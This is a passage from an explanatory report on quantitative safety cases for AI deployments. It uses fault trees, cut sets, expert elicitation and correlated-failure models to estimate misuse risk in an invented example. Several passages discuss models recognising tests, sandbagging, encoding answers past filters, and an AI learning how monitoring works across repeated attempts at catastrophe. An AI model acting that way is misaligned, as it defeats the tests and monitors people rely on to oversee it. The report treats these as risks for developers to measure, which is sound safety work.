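Dropping account review would save the developer money and keep the average risk, at 0.0006, below the threshold. If the model turns out to be capable, however, the risk without account review is 0.0012, which is over the threshold. The developer would therefore have an even chance of running a deployment that it would have refused to run had it known the model was capable. With all three safeguards, the risk stays below the threshold even if the model is capable. A developer should therefore decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the average or to the worse case.

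The threshold also covers every catastrophe the deployment might cause, while this tree covers only one top event. The combined probability of the other top events has to fit within the remaining 0.0008. Murray and colleagues recommend translating a general threshold into a limit for each scenario, which requires judging how much of the overall risk the scenario represents.

A different threshold could reverse the decision. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch was a probability below one in ten million per year, and the total here is 2,000 times that limit. Even if the developer reduced C to 0.001, the total would be four times the limit. In aviation, the regulator sets the threshold. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

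### Counting trials

The most direct evidence for a probability is a count of failures in a series of trials. Suppose testers attack the output filter *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for reasonably large *n*. Sixty attacks without a failure give an upper bound of about 5%, which would support the figure for F2.

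By the same rule, the developer would need about 30 clean trials for F1 and 15 for F3, bringing the total for all three safeguards to 105. Testing the safeguards together would take about 3,000 attacks without a success, because their combined failure probability is 0.001. The tree avoids most of these trials by multiplying the separate results, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Confidence in the result is also slightly lower, because the chance that three separate 95% bounds all hold is only about 86%.

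The bound applies to real use only if the trials represent real use. Since F2 describes a determined user's whole effort, each of the 60 trials must also be one, perhaps days of work by a skilled tester. Sixty rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial. If there were no failures in the 1,000 staged situations in Balesni and colleagues' example, the upper bound would be 0.3%, but only for situations like those.

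Trials don't help with W, because the developer would need about 15,000 years without a theft to support a figure of 0.0002 a year.

### Incident records

To estimate M and W, a developer might look at what criminals have done before, but a list of incidents doesn't give a rate. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use incident reports to classify the causes of AI failures, but decline to calculate rates from them because the reports rarely record how much people were using the system. They mention an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case proves that such errors happen, but estimating how often would also require knowing how many customers asked. Pan and colleagues want public registries to include the number of deployed systems, hours of work or calls to software tools.

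A record without incidents can be informative too. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their frequency. But the limit is loose, since by the 3/*n* rule thirty years without an attack would give an upper bound of about 10% a year. Even that bound would hold for the next year only if it resembled the last thirty, and the worry is that AI will make it different.

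Estimates vary even for common crimes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, needed to know what share of victims pay when ransomware locks up their data. Two firms that track ransomware put it at about 30%. A survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% had paid and recovered their data, a figure that may be higher because the survey asked each company about its worst attack. Murray and colleagues chose 30%. They also note that attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet, so there is very little public information about how often each step of an attack succeeds.

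### Asking experts

When analysts lack counts and records, they turn to expert judgement, as nuclear regulators have long done. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of an imagined attack in which a criminal gang breaks into a large company. Experts estimated the probability that the gang would succeed in creating and installing its malware. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% for a gang without AI.

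To connect the estimate to an AI model's abilities, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts looked at five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could reliably solve and estimated the gang's chance of success with that model's help. They spent at most 15 minutes per puzzle writing down a first estimate, discussing it and revising it.

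The experts thought that the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model that could solve all the puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. These ranges come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven completed all the estimates, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding the question.

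The remaining experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed about a model that could solve the fourth puzzle. Members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the other said 33%. The first group argued that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle and that using a model well is itself a rare skill. The gap between the groups was several times larger than the effect of the models then available. Adding more puzzles wouldn't close the gap, because the experts disagreed about what success at puzzles implies for real attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest comparing how people perform real tasks with and without AI.

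### Nine models of cyberattacks

The later cyber report applied the approach to whole attacks. Its companion papers include *The role of risk modeling in advanced AI risk management* by Touzet and colleagues (2025), which reviews practice in five safety-critical industries. As Murray and colleagues describe it, that paper recommends a structured approach to AI risk that draws on probabilistic risk assessment and causal trees. The cyber report covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In each one, the expected damage is a product of four factors:

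expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the estimate without AI was based on 10 gangs each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. This gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year, so the probability of at least one successful attack would make little sense as a measure. The researchers also calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs, which they considered plausible.

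The 6.4% comes from an AND gate. The gang has to get in, move through the company's network (65%), collect its data (90%), encrypt it (80%) and complete several other steps. The estimate for each step is the chance that it succeeds if the previous one did. Where there are several ways to complete a step, the researchers use an OR gate if the gang can try them all and a "choice" gate if it can try only one. Two independent methods that work 50% and 30% of the time would give 65% under an OR gate, but no more than 50% under a choice gate.

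Murray and colleagues considered a full attack tree, which would show every route through a particular company's network, but rejected it because networks vary, data on particular networks are scarce and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to help with the small-business ransomware scenario. The simpler model still required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds. The levels came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

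For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers turned these answers into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. For quantities without such natural limits, such as numbers of gangs or dollars, they used a related curve called PERT. Its mean is

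(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

The mean can be well above the best guess. Suppose an expert thinks the probability of F2 in the invented example is most likely 0.05 but could be anything from 0.01 to 0.4. The formula gives a mean of about 0.1, which doubles the probability of the first cut set and raises the total from 0.0002 to 0.0003. A developer that multiplied the experts' best guesses would miss this increase.

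The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to get a range of results. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, that pessimism carries through to the result. The spread in the results reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not chance variation from year to year. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would separate the two, but they left it out to keep the first version simple.

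The results suggested that the leading AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The estimates were often very uncertain. For small-business ransomware, the estimated chance of getting into a network with such a system's help ranged from 18% to 93%, with a peak at about 66%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI makes easier.

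The researchers also assumed that the attackers had full use of the AI system. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying the estimated risk by the probability that an attacker gets past them. In the invented example, that probability comes from F1, F2 and F3. A developer could use a study like this to estimate the danger from an unprotected model, but would still need its own evidence about the safeguards.

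### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the parts of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

On the scenario that the human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, differed more and were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher.

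Some of the simulated answers were also inconsistent. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts had argued that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages by itself. Human experts make mistakes too, and one gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

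In a safety case, underestimating a probability is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer might reasonably use simulated experts to identify the most important events, then ask human experts about those events. The human experts need checking too. In one experiment, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer.

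### Using bands instead of exact figures

Some analysts avoid exact probabilities altogether. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI with bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude. In their framework, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors trace pathways forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from possible harms, and record their assumptions and uncertainty. They then combine likelihood with severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix. For likelihood, Murray and colleagues report, the framework suggests this formula:

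P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

In the invented example, the three factors for the hosted service would be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001, where 0.001 is the probability that all three safeguards fail. Their product is 0.0001, the same as the probability of the first cut set. The theft of the weights would need a separate calculation.

If each band covered a factor of ten, the total of 0.0002 would fall in the band from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the developer could say that the whole band was within Clymer and colleagues' threshold. But the release without account review, at 0.0006, would fall in the same band, so the bands wouldn't show what the reviewers contribute. Multiplying bands also widens the range quickly, and the product of three such bands would cover a factor of a thousand.

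Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", although Wisakanto is one of them. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require more precision than the evidence supports, so an assessor who can't tell 0.0002 from 0.0006 doesn't have to write down either. It is less suitable for a developer whose estimate is close to the threshold, or who has to choose between two safeguards.

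### Why test results may not carry over

Whatever method the analyst uses, many estimates will depend on tests before release. Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the exact configuration the developer tested. If the developer changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use, it has to retest whatever the change affects. For example, a developer that adds web search in the fourth month can no longer rely on its original estimate of C for the remaining eight months, because a model with internet access may be able to give more help.

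Testers may also have less time and freedom than attackers. A team with two weeks and a list of approved methods could miss something that a determined group finds in a year. Tests can also be easier than a real attack, as when evaluations of hacking ability reduce or disable a model's usual safeguards. Such tests help estimate C but provide no evidence about F1 or F2.

A harder problem arises if the model can recognise a test. It might then refuse dangerous requests more reliably for testers than for customers, which would make F1 look too low. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would also make C look too low. The output filter is less exposed because it is a separate program, but testers still need realistic answers to run through it.

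Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with a C of 0.5, and the model then fails every test of dangerous ability. Suppose also that an incapable model would always fail, and that a capable one would appear to fail with probability *s*, because it recognised the tests or the testers didn't bring out its full ability. The new value of C is then *s* / (1 + *s*).

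To get C down to 0.001, the developer has to show that *s* is about 0.1%. If *s* is 1%, C falls only to about 0.01, and the total is 0.000004 instead of 0.0000004. If *s* is 20%, C is about 0.17 and the total is about 0.00007, still about a third of the figure before any testing.

Repeating the same tests won't necessarily reduce *s*. A model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the thousandth, so the 3/*n* rule would give a low upper bound on the wrong quantity. The developer needs different evidence, such as the model's results after training on proxy tasks, or tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

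## How can sub-trees add detail without enlarging the main tree?

The tree for the invented deployment has only six basic events, and each leaves out a lot of detail. "Output filtering fails" might cover a filter that misses a disguised answer, a server that crashes or an engineer who switches the filter off by mistake. If the developer drew this much detail for every event in the main tree, the tree would soon be too large for anyone to check. Engineers avoid this by developing an event in a separate tree, called a sub-tree.

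### The transfer symbol

On a fault tree, a triangle called a transfer symbol marks a branch that continues elsewhere. A "transfer in" triangle on the main tree links to a matching "transfer out" triangle on the sub-tree, which may be on another page. The main tree then needs only the exact definition and probability of the sub-tree's top event.

NASA's handbook calls the events in the middle of a tree "sub-top events", because a cause in the main tree is the top event of its own sub-tree. The handbook also uses a diamond for an event that the analyst has left undeveloped because it matters too little or because information is missing. A developer could start with diamonds and replace some with transfer symbols as it learns more.

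Suppose that the output filter in the invented deployment is really two filters, both running on one service. The sub-tree for F2, with figures as invented as the rest, would be:

- **F2: Output filtering fails**, through an OR gate:
  - Both filters miss the dangerous answers, through an AND gate:
    - Filter A misses them (0.2)
    - Filter B misses them (0.2)
  - The filtering service is down during the attack, and answers go out unfiltered (0.01)

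If the filters miss independently, the AND gate gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.0496, or about 0.05. F2 already had this value, so the main tree is unchanged and its total is still about 0.0002. Readers of the main tree don't need to know there are two filters.

### When one number can replace a sub-tree

An analyst can replace a sub-tree with one number only if it shares no basic event with the rest of the tree. Engineers call such a sub-tree a module. The sub-tree for F2 is a module as long as an outage affects only the filters.

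But suppose that the same service also flags suspicious accounts for the reviewers, so that an outage disables account review too. F3 is still 0.2 in total, but 0.01 of that now comes from the outage. When the service is running, the reviewers fail with a probability of about 0.192. The analyst has to calculate the two cases separately:

Service down: 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01

Service running: 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.192 = 0.0076

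The filters and the reviewers therefore fail together with a probability of 0.0176. Multiplying by 0.1 for refusal training gives 0.00176 for the failure of all three safeguards, instead of about 0.001. The top event becomes more likely as well:

P(top event) ≈ 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.00176 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.00028

The figures for F2 and F3 would each look correct if checked separately, but multiplying them would be a mistake. The minimal cut sets make this easier to see, because one is now {C, M, F1, outage}, in which the outage alone removes two safeguards. That cut set has a probability of 0.0001, the same as the whole hosted attack had before.

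The outage must therefore appear under the same name in both branches. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of methods for calculating how often safety equipment fails, explains that a basic event and its repetition are physically the same event. Software can recognise this only if the names match. If one team writes "filtering service down" and another writes "account flags unavailable", the software will treat them as two independent events and the total will go back to about 0.0002. NASA's advice to agree on a naming scheme before drawing the tree is important because it helps prevent this error.

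A fault tree with a repeated event is no longer strictly a tree, because two branches end in the same event. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) allows for this by defining fault trees as graphs in which gates may share inputs. It treats all basic events as independent, on the grounds that any dependence has a common cause, which the analyst should draw as a shared event. The analyst can do this for a known cause such as an outage, but not for one that nobody can identify.

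### Finding the modules

In a small tree, an analyst can find the modules by eye. For larger trees, *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) uses an algorithm that follows each branch to the bottom before starting the next, from left to right, and records the order of its visits. A gate is the head of a module if the algorithm visits the events below it only between first reaching the gate and leaving it. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

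In the invented example, the algorithm visits the two filters and the outage under F2, leaves F2, and then reaches the outage again under F3, so neither F2 nor F3 is a module. The gate above them, "a user gets past the safeguards on the hosted model", is a module because both visits to the outage take place beneath it. The developer can therefore move the boundary up to that gate, so that one sub-tree contains the whole hosted attack and passes a single probability of about 0.00035 to the main tree.

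Modules also save computing time. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) applies the method to attack trees, solving the smallest modules first and using their results in the larger ones. This helps most when the work grows exponentially with the size of the tree. If the branches of a tree share no events, every event in it is the head of a module.

A shared event can account for most of a system's failure probability. Andrews (2024), in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory for Fault Tree Analysis (D2T2)*, analysed an industrial cooling system with a main circuit and backups that depend on the same power supply. He did separate calculations for when the power fails and when it works, much like the two lines for the filtering service. The system's failure probability was about 0.0015, of which about 0.001 came from the power supply alone.

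Andrews also analysed two pumps that share a load, so that if one fails, the other is more likely to fail. He put the pair in a separate small model and passed only the probability that both fail, about 0.0017, to the fault tree. Treating the pumps as independent would have given about 0.000005. A single number can therefore represent dependent events if they are all in the same module. Andrews warns that such events may be far apart in the tree, in which case the analyst must first bring them together.

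Even when the modules share no events, the timing of their failures can distort the calculation. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* cautions that multiplying average probabilities does not generally give the average probability of the top event. Suppose that attackers gradually learn to defeat two safeguards, and that each safeguard's failure probability rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over a year. Each average is 0.1, so multiplying them gives 0.01 for a double failure. The true average is about 0.013, because both safeguards are weakest at the end of the year. The analyst should combine the probabilities at each point in time and then average the results.

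### Linking event trees to fault trees

An event tree can also use sub-trees, as in the Reactor Safety Study, where fault trees supplied the branch probabilities. Nuclear analysts mostly keep the event tree small and put the details into large fault trees. The same power supply may appear in several of those fault trees, so software has to link them along each path through the event tree to avoid counting one power failure as several independent ones.

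In the reverse arrangement, the event tree is large and the fault trees are small. The analyst makes the state of each shared system an early branch. In the invented deployment, the first branch would be whether the filtering service is running, and later branches would be whether each safeguard works. The two lines of the outage calculation correspond to the two outcomes of the first branch. Once a path fixes the state of the service, the analyst can multiply the remaining probabilities along it. But every new yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so ten shared systems could produce 1,024 combinations before the first safeguard.

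Cederlöf found this problem in a thesis on nuclear plants with several small reactors. A master event tree showed the accident sequences very clearly, but it grew quickly as she added reactors, and a large one could be extremely difficult to read. A single fault tree, or a mixture of the two methods, worked better for large models but made the sequences harder to follow.

Nusbaumer and Rauzy (2013) write that experts had debated the choice between fault tree linking and event tree linking "extensively, if not emotionally" for two decades. In *Fault tree linking versus event tree linking approaches*, they work out how far the two are mathematically equivalent. Epstein and Wakefield, in *What's Wrong with the Fault-Tree Linking Approach for Complex PRA Models?*, think that nuclear analysts choose mainly for historical or economic reasons, such as which method an earlier team used.

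An AI developer starting afresh can choose based on how many shared services its system has. If there are only one or two, early branches in an event tree make the dependence obvious to readers without special software. With dozens, large fault trees are probably the only practical option.

### Component fault trees and GSN modules

Component fault trees divide the analysis by system component instead of by the branches of one tree. Each component has its own small fault tree, with "ports" where failures enter and leave. In the invented deployment, the filtering service would be one component, and its outage would leave through a port connected to both the filters and account review. *ALFRED* (2021) notes that component fault trees have the same expressive power as ordinary ones, and that analysts can convert them to ordinary ones by removing the elements for incoming and outgoing failures.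 It lists one drawback, which is that analysts have to pass every dependency through a port or something similar. The calculation will omit any connection that nobody has drawn.

This method also distinguishes between identical components and a single shared component, which are easy to confuse. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives the example of a system with two identical processors and one power supply. The analyst models the processor once and uses the model twice, but each processor has its own failures. The power supply is a single component that both processors depend on. If filters A and B were of the same type, the developer could reuse one diagram for both but would have to keep their failures separate. Treating the two misses as one event would raise F2 from 0.05 to about 0.21.

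Dividing a tree by component suits large organisations because their teams are often already divided the same way (*Model-Based Reliability and Safety*, 2021). An AI developer's security team could maintain the sub-tree for stolen weights while another team maintained the one for account review, and they would have to agree only on what passes between the two sub-trees.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller tried the method at Siemens on a small rover that brakes to avoid collisions. The rover measures distance with ultrasound and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. A network can miss a pedestrian without any part of it breaking, so Zeller added "deficiencies" to the component fault trees. A deficiency is a weakness combined with a condition that triggers it. In a language model, the weakness might be poor refusal training in a rare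 language, and the trigger would be a user writing in that language.

Zeller reported that different experts could build the component trees and fit them together, and that some components could have more detail than others. He could find the cut sets that led to a collision or an unintended stop, but he couldn't tell how likely they were because he had no way to put probabilities on the deficiencies. An AI developer that used his method would have the same problem with F1.

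The developer can divide the argument of the safety case in a similar way. A GSN diagram can consist of modules, so that a goal in one module relies on a goal that another module supports. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, wanted such a structure because the volume of detailed analysis can obscure the main argument. When they studied industrial safety cases, they always had to add notes and cross-references to find the argument, although it was often convincing once they had found it.

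One of their examples is a system with two parallel channels, which is safe enough so long as the channels fail independently. The evidence that it is safe must include a check for shared failures as well as the failure rates. A GSN module for the output filter should likewise include its assumptions along with its result. Its goal might be that F2 is no more than 0.05, assuming that no other safeguard uses the filtering service. If the module for account review mentions the same service, a reader who compares the two will notice the conflict.

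### How far to subdivide

Sub-trees make it easy to add too much detail. NASA recommends developing a fault tree to the level at which the best failure data are available, and says going further is often unnecessary. The analyst should still go further if somebody has to make a decision about a smaller part, or if events may not be independent because they share something such as power.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical about fine detail in models of AI risk. A more detailed model needs more data, and the available data are sparse and often biased. Some of the model's probabilities will be little better than guesses, and the result may be very sensitive to them. Jackson and colleagues warn of a "false sense of accuracy" and suggest that simpler models may give more stable results.

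The number of possible correlations between pairs of inputs grows much faster than the number of inputs. The original main tree has six basic events, which form 15 pairs, while the version with two filters and a named outage has eight, which form 28. Most current risk models assume that all such pairs are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it.

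The outage supports adding detail, since a developer that left F2 and F3 as single events could have missed the shared service and underestimated the risk. But the extra detail was useful because it exposed a dependence and because the developer could find evidence for it. Splitting the reviewers' failures into tiredness, haste and poor instructions would probably not expose a dependence, and the developer would probably lack evidence for each cause. It would have to make three guesses, when it could instead test the reviewers as a whole with a staged attack.

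Subdividing also changes the evidence the developer needs. Testing the two filters separately would take about 30 clean trials instead of 60, but only the 60 joint trials would test whether the filters miss the same attacks. However, there is a better than even chance that none of those 60 trials would coincide with an outage. The developer should probably test the two filters together and take the outage figure from its records.

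### Can developers reuse sub-trees?

Many AI developers face the same threats, so they could share parts of their trees. Jackson and colleagues ask how far risk models could be built from common components, such as standard descriptions of an attacker's steps. For cybersecurity, they suggest starting with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They know of no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Developers would also have to agree on definitions, and someone would have to keep the shared parts up to date.

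In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed reusable templates and patterns for the argument of a safety case. A template is a blueprint for a complete case, while a pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning that a developer can combine with others. One pattern is for systems that keep changing after release. Another is for systems with no agreed right answers to test against, where the developer argues from a comparison with whatever people used before. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

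A developer can use a template as a reminder to argue that its filter works, and a shared sub-tree as a reminder that the filter may be down, but neither gives the probability of failure. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* argues that a component's fault tree improves with reuse, because engineers have more chances to uncover systematic faults. An AI developer could also benefit from this, since it may use one filter with several models. But the filter's miss rate depends on the model, and a filter that catches a weaker model's answers may miss those of a stronger model that can encode its answers. The developer can therefore reuse the diagram, but has to estimate the probability again for each model.

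### Keeping a change inside one sub-tree

A safety case should last as long as the system, so the developer will have to revise the case's trees many times. The developer can confine a change to one sub-tree if the sub-tree is a module before and after the change, and the change doesn't alter the definition of the sub-tree's top event or the probability of any event outside the sub-tree.

If the developer replaces filter B with one that misses only 10% of attacks, and account review doesn't depend on the filtering service, F2 falls to about 0.03 and the total falls from 0.0002 to about 0.00016. The developer doesn't have to reopen the sub-trees for account review or stolen weights. If account review does depend on the service, the developer has to recalculate the whole hosted attack, and the better filter reduces the total from 0.00028 to 0.00024. Moving account review to a separate service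 instead would reduce the total more, to about 0.0002. If the model instead stopped answering whenever the service was down, an outage could no longer let an attack through, and the total would be about 0.00018.

Changes to the model itself are much harder to contain. A new version may be more capable, which changes C, and may refuse less reliably, which changes F1. It may also write answers that the filters don't recognise, and thieves may try harder to steal its weights. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds on another developer's model, that model can change without notice and invalidate the evidence in the safety case.

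Some changes affect the top event without altering the probability of any other event in the main tree. If engineers move account review onto the filtering service to save money, F2 is still about 0.05 and F3 is still 0.2, but the probability of the top event rises by almost 40%. A developer that checks only the numbers passed up from the sub-trees won't notice this rise. It has to search for the modules again after every change, including changes that seem unrelated to safety.

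This is easier if the trees are connected to an up-to-date description of the system. In *Model-Connected Safety Cases*, Retouniotis (2020) linked safety arguments to the system's design and failure analysis so that software could construct and maintain parts of the argument. He tried the method on a case study based on the Boeing 787's brakes. The developer also has to record how it reached each result. Wilson and colleagues found that safety cases often omitted the formulas and assumptions behind their calculations, such as an approximation that was valid only because the probabilities were small. When the data changed, somebody had to work out the missing formulas and assumptions again.

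## What happens when the failures are correlated?

The total of 0.0002 for the invented deployment assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. Failures are positively correlated if one makes another more likely. For example, a disguise that gets an attacker's request past refusal training may also get the answer past the output filter and keep the staff who review the account from noticing anything odd. The total could then be far too low even if F1, F2 and F3 were each correct.

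### Why AND gates are so sensitive

If the safeguards are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.001. But the three separate probabilities (0.1, 0.05 and 0.2) allow many other answers. The joint probability could be zero, if at least one safeguard always stops what the others miss. It can't be higher than 0.05, the smallest of the three, because all the safeguards can't fail more often than the filter does. It reaches 0.05 if every attack that defeats the filter also defeats refusal training and account review. In that case:

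P(top event) ≈ 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.0002) = 0.0051

This is about 25 times the original total and five times the threshold of 0.001.

An OR gate is much less sensitive to correlation than this AND gate, where wrongly assuming independence could make the estimate 50 times too low. If the same three failures were under an OR gate, the event above it would have a probability of about 0.32 with independent failures, and correlation could only move that to between 0.2 and 0.35. Positive correlation lowers the probability because the failures overlap more often. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence under an OR gate will therefore usually overestimate the risk, but not by much.

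The analyst can avoid the assumption by using conditional probabilities. Clymer and colleagues give the rules for combining two events:

P(A and B) = P(A, given B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Suppose the filter fails against 25% of the attacks that have beaten refusal training, instead of 5% of attacks in general, and account review fails against 40% of those that have beaten both. The joint probability is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01, ten times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and the total is 0.0011. The total exceeds the threshold whenever the joint probability is above 0.009.

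### The beta factor

A developer will seldom have good estimates of those conditional probabilities. Reliability engineers often use a simpler model with one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that disable all the similar components at once. For three identical components that each fail with probability *q*:

P(all three fail) ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]³

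The first term is the common-cause failure. The second is the chance that all three fail separately.

The three safeguards aren't identical, so the developer needs a convention for choosing *q*. One option is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1. If a tenth of failures are shared, the joint probability is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107, and the total is:

P(top event) ≈ 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.0107 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.0012

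The deployment met the threshold when the failures were assumed to be independent, but it doesn't once they are correlated. Almost all of the joint probability comes from the shared term, so adding safeguards of the same kind would barely help. The last column of this table adds a fourth safeguard, which also fails with probability 0.1 and has the same shared causes.

| β | All three safeguards fail | Top event | Top event with a fourth safeguard |
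|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00011 |
| 0.05 | 0.0059 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 0.0205 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 |

The total crosses the threshold when β is about 0.08. But if the developer applies the 10% to the smallest probability instead of the geometric mean, the shared term is 0.005 and the total is about 0.0007, which is acceptable. Whether the company could release the model would then depend on which convention it used, and neither has much theory behind it. A developer that uses a beta factor should show the result under both.

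*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) splits failures in a similar way for three AI agents that answer the same question, with a voter that takes the majority answer. The vote fails if a shared failure affects all three agents or if at least two fail separately. If *q* and β were both 0.1, the vote would fail about 3.3% of the time instead of 2.8%. Correlation makes less difference here because two failures out of three are fairly common even without it. The voter is also a single point of failure, so adding agents can't bring the system's failure probability below the voter's. The paper suggests sending disagreements to a human reviewer, but that wouldn't help when all the agents give the same wrong answer.

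AI developers will find it hard to choose a value for β. Operators of pumps and valves can look at long records of similar equipment, but nobody has such a record for refusal training and output filters. There is also reason to expect a higher β when the threat is deliberate than when failures are accidental, because an attacker who has to get past three safeguards has an incentive to look for one method that works on all of them.

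### Shared ignorance

Two safeguards can also fail together more often than expected because the developer is wrong about both in the same way. Suppose they have the same failure rate, but the developer doesn't know what it is and considers 0.01 and 0.19 equally likely. The average is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives 0.01 for a double failure. The correct calculation treats the two possibilities separately:

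0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.0181

The difference between 0.01 and 0.0181 is the variance of the unknown rate. With three such safeguards, the joint probability would be about 0.0034 instead of 0.001, so the relative error grows with each added safeguard.

This differs from common-cause failure because no shared event makes the safeguards fail at the same time, so there is none to draw in the fault tree. If the developer knew the rate, the failures would be independent. They are correlated only in the developer's estimates, because a failure of one safeguard is evidence about the other. Once the first has failed, the rate is very probably 0.19, and the probability that the second will fail rises from 0.1 to 0.181. The developer can remove the correlation by testing either safeguard until the rate is clear.

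Shared ignorance can easily arise when one red team tests everything. In the invented deployment, the developer might not know how its testers compare with real attackers. If the true failure rates were equally likely to be all half or all 1.5 times the estimates, the averages of F1, F2 and F3 would stay the same, but the joint probability would rise from 0.001 to 0.00175 and the total to about 0.00028. That is a smaller increase than a beta factor of 0.1 produces, but a developer may have both problems. A Monte Carlo simulation omits this effect if it draws each failure rate separately, but the analyst can include it by drawing one value for the testers' skill and using it for all three safeguards.

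The arithmetic is the same if the failure rate really varies, for example because some attackers are much more skilled than others. In that case, testing will not remove the correlation, however much is done.

### Repeated attempts

The calculations so far concern one malicious user's whole effort. Clymer and colleagues also consider an AI system that makes repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe by itself, under a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempt. Each attempt succeeds, gets caught, or fails without anybody noticing. If every attempt is independent of the others, then:

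P(an attempt succeeds before one is caught) = P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

With probabilities of 0.01 for success and 0.19 for getting caught, the result is 0.01 / 0.20, or 5%. The formula adds up the chances of succeeding at the first attempt, at the second after an unnoticed failure, and so on:

0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.8² × 0.01 + … = 0.05

A developer that considered only the 1% chance that a single attempt succeeds would underestimate the risk fivefold. But if catching one attempt didn't stop later ones, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, so the response to a failed attempt is also an important safeguard.

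Clymer and colleagues point out that the formula no longer holds if the system learns between attempts. The system may learn how the monitoring works from an attempt that fails unnoticed. Suppose one such failure raises its chance of success to 0.05 per attempt and lowers its chance of getting caught to 0.15. The overall risk is then 0.01 + 0.8 × (0.05 / 0.20), or 21%. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success. In this example, measuring after one practice attempt would give 25%, a slight overestimate that errs on the side of caution.

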